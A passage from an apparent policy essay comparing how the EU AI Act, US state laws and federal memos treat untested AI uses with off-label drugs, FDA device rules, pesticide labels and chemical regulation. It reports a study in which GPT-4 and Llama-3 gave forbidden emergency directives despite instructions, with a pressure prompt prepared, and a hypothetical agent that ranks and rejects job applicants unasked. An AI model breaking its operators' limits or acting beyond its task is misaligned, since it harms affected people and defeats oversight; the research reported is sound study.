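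Schnurr also describes a much less clear case, in which a company gives a general assistant to all its employees. The human resources staff still rank candidates themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. The company never decided to use AI for recruitment, but if these uses count as a change of purpose, it has become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing.

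CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer at the firm William Fry who calls this prospect a "massive time bomb". Its example is an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot even though Microsoft has forbidden that use. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of keeping burdens proportionate to risk. But a high threshold also has a drawback, because an applicant whom the assistant ranks last in an informal comparison may lose the job just as surely as one whom a purpose-built tool rejects.

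### Changes after clearance

A high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another business makes the change, that business becomes the provider.

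Unlike most re-evaluation triggers in the safety frameworks, this one depends partly on context. New tools can set it off if they affect accuracy, oversight or another requirement, even when the model stays the same. The provider doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. Schnurr notes that EU guidance on product rules in general lets a manufacturer keep test results for the parts that a modification doesn't affect, much as Srivastava proposed for AI evidence.

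In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a system cleared for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that assesses candidates from videos. These changes are likely to be substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only extends the original system to all its vacancies, lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or retrains the system on the past year's applications. It is also unclear if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, even though models from the same developer can behave very differently.

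A provider that first assessed the system for every kind of job, and planned for regular retraining, can make these changes later without a new assessment, but one that assessed it only for shop jobs will have to reassess it more often. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to test more contexts at the start, and also to describe the first assessment more broadly than their tests justify.

Schnurr's hospital example shows a change that the rule can fail to cover. One system estimates the risk of a patient's operation. A second suggests anaesthetic doses based partly on that estimate, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward alarms afterwards. The maker of the first system updates it, as planned in its assessment, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range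 their makers tested. The ward alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed them and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that regulators might require periodic checks for this, and acknowledges that they would add to the cost of compliance. The checks seem worthwhile for systems in sensitive uses, since providers could otherwise replace most of a system over several years without ever reassessing the whole.

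The chatbot with the payment card never needed a conformity assessment, so there is no original record to compare the new version with. The rule on substantial modification applies only to systems that are already high-risk. A provider can keep adding tools to a general assistant without triggering the rule, as long as none of them gives the assistant a listed purpose.

### High-risk duties from 2027

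The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The delay came partly from missing technical standards, which providers need in order to know what counts as accurate or robust enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and were still working on the rest.

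So until December 2027, the firm can rank its 300 applicants without a conformity assessment. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they don't make the firm test the assistant as the Act will. Except for the uses it bans, the AI Act in practice now permits untested uses by default, even those on its high-risk list.

The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In the Commission's draft, the cut-off is August 2, 2026, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. This spares businesses from reassessing products that have worked for years, but the systems with the oldest evidence may be the last to be tested again.

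When the duties start, the Act will offer a narrow conditional permission. A provider can test a high-risk system on real people before clearing it, if it has a written plan, registers the test, obtains the participants' informed consent and accepts supervision by the authorities. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks applicants could try it on a limited number of them. Schnurr finds no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, although developers regularly test new versions on a share of their users.

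### Can the Act handle agents?

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the Act already covers AI agents. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the existing rules for models and systems apply. In its draft guidelines, the Commission adds that regulators should judge several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. For example, a company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the shortlist.

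Schnurr doesn't dispute that the Act covers agents, but objects that Article 25 assumes somebody decides to put a system to a new purpose, when an agent may arrive at that purpose by itself. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear an inbox that contains job applications, and the agent ranks them, invites five people to interview and rejects the others. The manager did not ask for a ranking, and the vendor may have excluded recruitment as a use in all its materials.

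Paragraph 12 would solve the problem for an agent that its provider advertises for any task, because the provider would already be responsible for the high-risk uses. If the provider has excluded recruitment, Article 25 applies only when someone has changed the system's purpose, and it is hard to say that the manager did. Under the Act, the provider is also supposed to classify the system before selling it, but the agent picks its tasks afterwards.

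The Commission is right that the Act's definitions cover agents, but that doesn't answer Schnurr's question about who has the duty to test. One possible answer is to require exclusions to work in practice, so a provider that rules out recruitment would also have to make its agent stop when it encounters job applications. The Act does not explicitly require this. Schnurr also asks for guidance on whether a vendor needs technical safeguards to rely on its exclusion under Article 25.

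### Tools and integrations in the Code of Practice

The Act sets separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A model's autonomy and its use of tools can help bring it into this group. Their developers have to assess and reduce severe risks wherever people use the models, whether or not the use is on the high-risk list.

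A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. According to the European Parliament's timeline, following the Code doesn't give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

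Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think this explanation no longer holds, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar rule. The Code's examples of changes that could undermine the explanation include access to more tools, more computing power when the model runs, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

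A developer that changes its own model should complete the new assessment before selling the changed version, which is close to default-deny. For other changes, such as a customer connecting the model to a new kind of system, the developer has a reasonable time to update its report after learning of a reason to do so, and people can use the model meanwhile. The boundary between these two kinds of change is uncertain. A developer that attaches a browser to an unchanged model has arguably changed only the system around it, but the Code counts access to tools among the things that can alter a model's risk.

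Like the safety frameworks, the Code covers only severe risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, large cyberattacks, and large-scale harmful manipulation. Giving a live browser to a model that is good at hacking would plainly matter under the Code. The payment card falls outside both the high-risk list and the Code.

### California and New York

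American states have mostly avoided rules about particular uses of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must also publish a report that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks.

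SB 53 does not require approval for a release, and it does not list uses that need testing. It also does not define when a modification becomes substantial, so each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides this. A company could therefore reasonably adopt a rule under which adding a new tool to an old model never counts as a substantial modification.

SB 53 affects untested uses mainly by making companies' own promises enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking the published framework. Skipping a new test may now be illegal if the company's framework requires one when deployment conditions change, but SB 53 permits the payment card without a test if the framework does. Because companies can now be penalized for breaking their promises, a careful company's promises are more credible, but every company also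 has a reason to promise less.

New York came closer to setting a default. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition was not quite default-deny, because it applied only if the risk was unreasonable, whether or not anyone had tested for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's.

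The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. Faster reports would help the state learn about harm from an untested use, but only after the use has begun.

### Testing by US government agencies

The strictest American rule for untested uses applies to federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-25-21, that sets minimum practices for agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. A use is high-impact when the AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety, or access to credit or employment.

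Before an agency starts a high-impact use, it has to test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, and write an assessment of the likely impact. It also has to monitor the system afterwards, train the staff who run it, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to make existing uses comply, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't. If a supplier won't give an agency access to the model's internals, the agency can test the model by sending it questions and examining the answers.

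An agency that wanted to rank 300 applicants with a general assistant would have to test it for that job first, whatever purpose the vendor had stated. The memo's requirement depends on how the agency uses the output, which avoids most of the difficulty the EU has with general-purpose systems. The agency also knows its applicants and procedures, which the vendor doesn't. But a small agency may have nobody who can design a good test, and dozens of agencies may test the same assistant separately.

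The memo lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular use, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations, but the officer has to report the waiver. It also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration, if the officer certifies and tracks them and people can opt in where practicable. An agency could therefore try the assistant on one vacancy before completing the full set of practices.

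The memo does not cover national security systems, so it would not have required the Defense Department to test Claude for autonomous weapons, the use that led to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

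## What happens when approved medicines may be used for unapproved purposes?

American law applies both defaults to medicines. A company may sell a drug only after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for some purpose, and may market it only for approved purposes. Once the drug is on sale, a doctor may also prescribe it for unapproved purposes, which is called off-label use. A drug's label therefore restricts the seller much more than the prescriber, whereas anyone who sprays a pesticide must follow its label.

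Suppose the FDA has approved a drug for epilepsy, and a doctor thinks it would relieve a patient's nerve pain. The doctor can prescribe it without asking anyone, but the drug company's sales representative can't visit to suggest that use. Dartmouth (2006), announcing a study of the practice, gave ordinary reasons for such prescriptions, such as that the approved drugs have failed or might interact badly with something else the patient takes.

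### Who has to prove what

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must show that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works. It needs new evidence to add another use to the label.

A doctor can prescribe a drug off-label without proving anything to the FDA. If the drug harms the patient, the patient can sue, but an off-label prescription isn't negligent in itself, so the patient has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. Insurers sometimes ask for evidence. Medicare's drug plans, for example, generally pay for an off-label use only if one of a few recognised reference works supports it.

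The ban on promotion stops companies from exploiting doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Without it, a company could win approval for whichever use was easiest to prove and advertise the drug for everything else. Here the government has the burden of proving in court that the company broke the law. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty and paid $3 billion to settle a case that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children. But that year a federal appeals court also overturned a salesman's conviction, ruling that the government could not prosecute truthful speech about a lawful off-label use. Worst Pills, Best Pills, published by the consumer group Public Citizen, complained that companies challenging the ban had often found "a sympathetic ear" in federal courts.

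Doctors need to hear about research on unapproved uses, and the company may know that research best. In January 2025 the FDA finalised guidance on what a company may send them, which it had first drafted in 2009, according to Mondaq's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Unapproved Uses*. The guidance covers journal reprints, clinical guidelines, reference texts and digital resources for clinicians, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. The company doesn't have to send the FDA a copy when it first shares the material.

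The company in the example could therefore send the doctor a sound published trial of its epilepsy drug in nerve pain, but not a brochure recommending the drug for that use. Goodwin's *How to (Finally) Get Your SIUU Out* (2025) notes that the final version gives more detail on the scientific standards for such publications and on keeping approved and unapproved uses separate. The protection is limited because the words "standing alone" let the FDA combine a mailed article with other evidence, such as sales targets for the unapproved use, and because the guidance does not cover messages to patients.

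### How common off-label use is, and how much harm it does

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a nationally representative 2001 survey of US doctors to study 160 commonly prescribed drugs. For each pairing of a drug with a diagnosis, they determined whether the FDA had approved it and, if not, whether strong scientific evidence supported it. They estimated that 21% of all use was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. About 15% of all use was therefore off-label with little or no scientific support.

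The rates varied widely. About 83% of gabapentin use was off-label; it is an epilepsy drug that doctors often give for pain. Among psychiatric drugs, only 4% of off-label use had strong support. "Little or no support" means that nobody had properly shown the drug to work for that purpose, not that anyone had shown it didn't. The data are 25 years old, so later trials may have supported some of these uses.

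Radley and colleagues did not measure what happened to the patients. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues, 2016) measured this for 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec, who started 151,305 drug treatments between 2005 and 2009. Doctors at the clinics could enter the reason for each treatment and its outcome in an electronic record, and the researchers used the reasons to identify off-label treatments.

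Eguale and colleagues found 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment when patients took drugs for approved uses, and 21.7 when they took them for off-label uses without strong evidence. After adjusting for differences between patients, they estimated that the risk was 54% higher for these off-label uses than for approved ones. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the risk was only 10% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. They describe this as the same risk as approved use, which is slightly too strong because their data are compatible with an increase of up to 38%.

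The unadjusted gap of 9.2 events per 10,000 months comes to about one extra adverse event for every 90 years of treatment. That may be acceptable for a drug that works, but the study measured only harms. Doctors also chose which patients got which drug. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, an outside expert named Dreischulte suggests that patients who get off-label drugs may already be more vulnerable, which could be why companies left them out of the original trials. This probably explains some of the difference, but it doesn't obviously explain why the extra harm was concentrated in the uses that lacked evidence.

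The Quebec results are a reason to distinguish unapproved uses from untested ones. A university may have tested an off-label use thoroughly even though the company never applied to add it to the label. If the same is true of AI, a default that permits only uses the developer has cleared will block some well-tested uses along with the untested ones.

### Avastin and fen-phen

The FDA approved Avastin in 2004 for colorectal cancer. The drug blocks a protein that makes blood vessels grow, and abnormal vessels in the eye cause wet macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. In 2005 eye doctors began injecting small amounts of Avastin into patients' eyes. Avastin's maker, Genentech, was already developing a related drug for the eye, Lucentis. It came out in 2006 at about $2,000 a dose, compared with roughly $50 for an eye-sized dose of Avastin.

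Genentech had little reason to pay for a trial that might favour the cheaper drug, so the US National Eye Institute funded one with about 1,200 patients. In 2011 the researchers reported that the two drugs had nearly the same effect on eyesight after a year. Doctors had already been using Avastin this way for six years. A strict default-deny rule would have prevented this, and approval might never have come if the only company able to apply for it did not want to. The practice was also risky because pharmacies had to divide each vial into many small syringes, and contaminated batches blinded some patients.

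The diet treatment fen-phen did lasting harm. It combined fenfluramine and phentermine, which the FDA had approved separately for short courses of weight loss. After a trial with 121 patients appeared in 1992, clinics began prescribing them together, often for many months, though the FDA had approved neither the combination nor long-term use. Americans got more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 1996. In 1997, doctors in Minnesota and North Dakota described 24 women with damaged heart valves who had taken the combination. Some of them needed surgery. Fenfluramine came off the market that September.

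Later research traced the damage to fenfluramine itself, not to the combination. Regulators had approved it for short courses, and the danger increased with the length of treatment. In the terms used earlier for AI systems, the product was the same but the task length and scale had changed. Doctors' individual judgment did little to prevent the harm, because thousands of them were relying on the same small trial. Doctors discovered the harm only after five years and millions of prescriptions.

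### Tabarrok's argument

In a 2000 article, *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok argued that the requirement to prove a drug's effectiveness should go, or become optional, while tests for safety could stay. The FDA demands proof that a drug works for its first use, but doctors can then prescribe it for other uses without such proof. Tabarrok reasoned that if doctors, hospitals and medical journals can judge the later uses well enough, they could judge the first one too. If they can't, the FDA ought to control off-label prescribing as well, but hardly anyone wants that because off-label drugs are part of standard care for many cancer patients and children.

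One reply is that later uses depend on the first approval. A doctor who gives the epilepsy drug for nerve pain already knows the usual doses, the common side effects and the dangerous interactions. Tabarrok can answer that safety tests would supply much of this knowledge. But the large trials that companies run to prove effectiveness also reveal side effects too rare to appear in small safety tests, so dropping the effectiveness requirement would also weaken safety testing.

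Critics can also point out that most off-label prescribing in 2001 lacked good supporting evidence. Off-label use is a fair sample of what doctors do when nobody has to prove effectiveness, so this counts against the idea that the medical profession will produce enough evidence by itself. Trials are expensive, and the knowledge they create benefits everyone, including competitors. The approval rule makes companies pay for trials, whereas the Avastin trial needed public money.

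Tabarrok's argument is convincing against a rule that every use must have its own approval, since medicine has no such rule and patients have benefited from off-label prescribing. It is much less convincing against requiring a first approval, because drugs prescribed off-label have always had one.

The argument also applies only partly to AI. When a doctor prescribes a drug for a new purpose, knowledge of its side effects remains useful because the drug enters much the same kind of body. But a chatbot's behavior in conversation was a poor guide to what the same model did with a browser.

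### AI devices and planned changes

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the FDA must authorise for an intended use. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, but none that used generative AI, which writes text or creates images. A typical authorised device does one narrow job, such as looking for signs of a disease in one type of scan. Doctors may generally use it off-label too.

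The FDA can authorise a medical device on much weaker evidence than a drug needs. Most devices qualify because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so each new device can inherit the gaps in the evidence for the one before it. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that, of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had registered by December 2025, researchers found only three that had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. A device that finds tumours accurately may well help patients even if nobody has run that test.

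AI software also changes more often than a pill does. A maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what results count as a pass, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes that pass its tests without a new application. For example, the maker of software that checks eye photographs for disease might plan to retrain it for a new camera. The plan might cover the update only if the software still finds at least 90% of diseased eyes.

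The FDA accepted the first such plans around 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans are a good way to avoid repeating a whole review for every update, but they do little for untested uses because the changes generally must stay within the device's intended use. The maker could plan for the new camera, but not for using the software to choose patients' treatments.

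### Medical advice from chatbots that nobody cleared

General chatbots give medical advice without authorisation. Under US law, whether a product is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and the makers of general models usually say they don't intend them for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) accepts that such models are not generally intended as devices. It also warns that the bounds of a generative device's intended use may be difficult to confirm, because one model can do so many things.

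A 2016 law also exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. Roughly, the software must give a health professional recommendations rather than specific orders, and explain their basis well enough for the professional to judge them independently. The FDA regards software for urgent decisions as a device, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to check its reasoning.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep chatbots within this exemption. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 not to give specific directives, especially in emergencies, because the FDA had not authorised them as devices. They then asked for advice in five medical fields, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They repeated each set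 of questions five times.

The models' final answers about preventive care all followed the rule. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance to the instructions didn't change the overall rates. The researchers had also prepared a message from a desperate intern to push the models into breaking the rule, but mostly didn't need it.

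Weissman and colleagues conclude that instructions of this kind can't confine a general model to an approved use. That seems right for these two models, which are now old, although the study was small and better safeguards might have worked. The results are weaker evidence that the output is dangerous. Advice to call an ambulance and give naloxone for an overdose counts as device-like, but a bystander should hear it. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. Llama-3 suggested aspirin for an opioid overdose, where it is useless, and for a stroke, which it can worsen if the cause is bleeding.

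They also compare such answers to off-label use, since a model approved for one medical purpose could easily answer questions about others. The comparison is too generous to today's general chatbots, because the FDA has not reviewed them for any use, while an off-label drug has passed a regulator's review for at least one.

Many of the people who ask for this advice are not doctors. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that 16% of US adults consult a chatbot about their health at least once a month. It also describes a study in which Bean and colleagues gave ordinary adults written medical scenarios and asked them what care to seek. The models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a group without them. A model's high score when tested alone can therefore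 greatly overstate how well it serves a patient at home.

Medical disclaimers have also become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. A user who sees a disclaimer at least knows that no doctor is involved.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses medical records that people upload, and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA should regulate it anyway. The agency can infer a product's intended use from its design and from the maker's knowledge of how customers use it, and OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms. Martin and Peile treat the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis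 as evidence of OpenAI's intent.

This argument is too broad by itself, since search engines don't stop people from diagnosing themselves either. It is stronger for a product that tailors its answers to a person's own records. It would also be odd if a one-line disclaimer could exempt a product that people predictably use for diagnosis. The European Commission tried to solve the same problem with its draft rule on assistants advertised for any task.

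### The FDA's position in 2026

The FDA has been more relaxed about chatbots than Martin and Peile would like. On January 6, 2026, it revised its guidance on decision-support software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that this was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that software advising patients or their carers still generally counts as a device. But according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said that if something simply provides information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion". In practice, general chatbots may give health information by default, even where they might count as devices under a strict reading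 of the guidance.

On August 18, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. It sorts the risk of each function along two scales. The first is what the software does, ranging from giving information, to directing a person's actions, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that explains a blood test would therefore need less evidence than one that changes a patient's insulin dose by itself.

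*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes how the testing might be modeled on the way doctors qualify, with exams, supervised practice and periodic re-examination. A device would first take benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety. Its maker would then check it in more realistic conditions, for instance by running it silently alongside doctors and comparing its answers with theirs. The analogy is limited, because a model that passes a medical exam hasn't also spent years with patients, as a person has, and may fail in ways no student would.

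The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would move these devices towards conditional permission. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. In one pilot scheme, however, it has already gone further by exempting some digital health products from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data from real use.

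The most important question for untested uses is which generative AI functions are devices, and Covington points out that the paper does not settle it. The paper also proposes no separate rules for agents, though it asks whether they need extra tests and oversight. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales but warned that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools.

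### Which of medicine's protections does an AI agent have?

Off-label prescribing is tolerable largely because of the conditions around it. An agent that works under a doctor keeps some of them, and a general assistant that a patient uses at home keeps very few:

| Protection in medicine | Agent that drafts orders for a doctor | General assistant used by a patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A regulator has reviewed the product for some use | Only if the FDA has authorised it, which it has not yet done for generative AI | No |
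| A trained person decides on each use | Yes, if the doctor really checks | No |
| Someone is clearly liable | The doctor, and perhaps the developer | Uncertain |
| Decisions affect one patient at a time | Partly | No, one update can reach every user |
| People report harm to a regulator | If it is an authorised device | No general duty for ordinary medical harm |
| The seller may not promote unapproved uses | If it is a device | Little restriction, if the company disclaims diagnosis and treatment |

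The trained intermediary matters most, but even doctors know less about approvals than the law seems to assume. In a national survey that Chen, Alexander and colleagues published in 2009, the average doctor correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only 55% of the time. UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* reports that Alexander concluded doctors need better ways to find the evidence. Still, a doctor can examine the patient, notice that a treatment isn't working and stop it.

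Checking an AI system's advice may be harder. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a 2026 paper on legal liability, argues that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that the model may cite real studies that don't support its claim. A doctor would have to look up every citation to know whether the studies support the claim. If an agent drafts 80 orders a day and the doctor spends ten seconds on each, the doctor is not doing the job that makes off-label prescribing acceptable. Some systems don't involve a doctor at all, such as the AI that renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot.

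Liability gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but it works badly if the person who is liable can't assess the risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in saying so, but they are right that a hospital usually can't examine a model's training or test it as widely as its developer can. The doctor knows more about the patient, so a sensible rule would probably make developers and doctors liable for different mistakes.

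The biggest difference between off-label prescribing and unevaluated AI use is scale. A doctor who wrongly believes that a drug helps with back pain might give it to 50 patients, while other doctors disagree and don't prescribe it. If an assistant with ten million users has the same false belief and one user in a hundred asks about back pain, 100,000 people get the bad advice, perhaps in the same week. Disagreement between doctors also helps researchers, since Eguale and colleagues could measure the harm from off-label use only because other patients were taking the drugs for approved purposes. If everyone gets the same advice from the same model, there may be nobody to compare them with. Fen-phen shows that medicine can have this problem too when a prescribing fashion catches on, but that took years, while a software update can reach users in hours.

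AI companies could track unapproved uses and their effects better than medicine does. Drug makers have to report serious unexpected side effects to the FDA, but doctors' reports are mostly voluntary, and many cases never reach the agency. Prescription records often omit the reason for the treatment. Robyn Tamblyn, one of the Quebec researchers, wants future records to include it so that regulators can monitor off-label uses, according to McGill University's *BEWARE*. A company that runs an AI agent can log the request, the reason the user gave and every action the agent took. It can also withdraw a feature from all users at once, whereas a drug company has to recall its product from pharmacies and patients' homes.

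The company usually can't see the outcome. Its log may show that the assistant told someone to wait a week before seeing a doctor, but not that the person was hospitalized before the week was over. Mistaken purchases are easier to detect, because a customer who finds one on a bank statement will probably complain.

The lack of a comparable limit on promoting AI products gets less attention than it should. Doctors may prescribe a drug for off-label uses, but the company that makes it can't advertise those uses, so it has a reason to run trials if it wants to promote them. An AI company can advertise a general assistant for almost anything outside regulated fields without testing it for each purpose. It can therefore profit from promoting untested uses, which American drug law was designed to prevent drug companies from doing.

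## Which products may be used only as approved?

In the US, doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, but a farmer who sprays a weedkiller on a crop it isn't approved for breaks federal law. Rules on industrial chemicals, aircraft and driverless cars also restrict what people do with a product after a regulator has allowed it onto the market.

### Pesticide labels

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews a pesticide's label before it registers the product for sale. The label lists the crops or places where people may apply the product and how much they may use. EPA's *Pesticide Labeling Consistency* repeats the saying "The label is the law", because anyone who uses a pesticide against its directions, including a home gardener, violates a federal statute.

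Suppose a pesticide label allows two litres per hectare on apple trees to kill aphids. A grower who sprays three litres, or sprays pears, commits an offence even if nobody is harmed. Spraying one litre is legal, and spraying the apple trees to kill caterpillars usually is too. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 16-228-1225* allows a lower dose, concentration or frequency unless the label prohibits it. It also allows use against an unlisted pest if the crop is on the label and regulators haven't limited the product to named pests. Federal law has similar exceptions.

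These exceptions roughly follow the evidence. If two litres on apples is safe for farm workers and for people who eat the fruit, one litre should be too. The kind of insect makes no difference to the residue on an apple. Pears may hold a different amount of residue, so the apple results don't show whether the product is safe on pears. The exception for lower doses still carries some risk, since a weak dose may leave resistant pests behind.

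To add a crop to a pesticide's label, the maker normally has to give EPA new evidence. Makers have little reason to pay for trials on a crop that few people grow, much as Genentech had little reason to test Avastin in the eye. The IR-4 Project, a publicly funded programme, has run trials for such crops since 1963. States can also register an extra use if the application documents a special local need, according to Bugwood Wiki's *Pesticide Labeling*. EPA can grant temporary exemptions in emergencies.

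Some states also review advice about the legal deviations. The Oregon Department of Agriculture's *Oregon Registration Guidance* (2021) requires people to submit any bulletin recommending such a deviation for review before distributing it.

### Significant new uses of chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA can permit a chemical and still require companies to ask before they use it in certain new ways. For example, a chemical might be safe in a coating that factory machines apply inside sealed chambers, but people would breathe it in if a company put it in spray paint.

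EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2023) explains that EPA must issue a formal rule to designate a use of a chemical as a "significant new use." The law requires EPA to consider the volume of the chemical, any change in the type of exposure, any increase in its amount and duration, and the expected methods of production and disposal. A company that wants to make or process the chemical for that use must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand, and EPA can then prohibit or limit the use. Until 2016, the company could go ahead if EPA did nothing before the deadline. Congress then required EPA to decide on every notice, so the company can no longer go ahead without a decision.

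By default, the law lets companies put a chemical to a new use without notifying EPA, but EPA can require notice even for uses it hasn't thought of. When it allows a new chemical under certain restrictions, it can define any departure from those restrictions as a significant new use, as it did in *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2025). The original restrictions bind only the company that applied to make the chemical. The rule extends them to every other maker and processor, but not to a customer who buys the finished paint.

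The rules exempt small quantities for research and ongoing uses. EPA sets a cut-off date to decide which uses count as ongoing. In one rule the date was August 20, 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Requires Advance Notice for Certain Chemical Uses*, and EPA treats any use that began later as new. Without a cut-off date, companies could escape the rule by starting a use while EPA was still consulting on it.

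Asking for permission is expensive. PolicyRisk's *EPA Proposes 90-Day Alerts for New Chemical Uses* gives EPA's estimate that a large business spends about $45,496 preparing a notice and pays a $37,000 fee, or roughly $82,500 in total. A small business pays about $21,500. Some companies will presumably abandon a harmless use because it wouldn't earn that much.

### How far twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport

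Pilots must keep to the limits in an aircraft's approved flight manual, such as its maximum weight and speed, unless an emergency forces them to deviate. Airlines must also follow limits on routes. The best-documented of these applies to aircraft with two engines, because if one engine fails over the ocean, the crew has to reach an airport on the remaining engine.

In 1953 US regulators required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, at the aircraft's speed on one engine. Airlines crossing the Atlantic had to detour towards Iceland or Greenland. Regulators exempted three-engine jets from the rule in 1964, but twins had to wait until jet engines had built up a long record of reliability.

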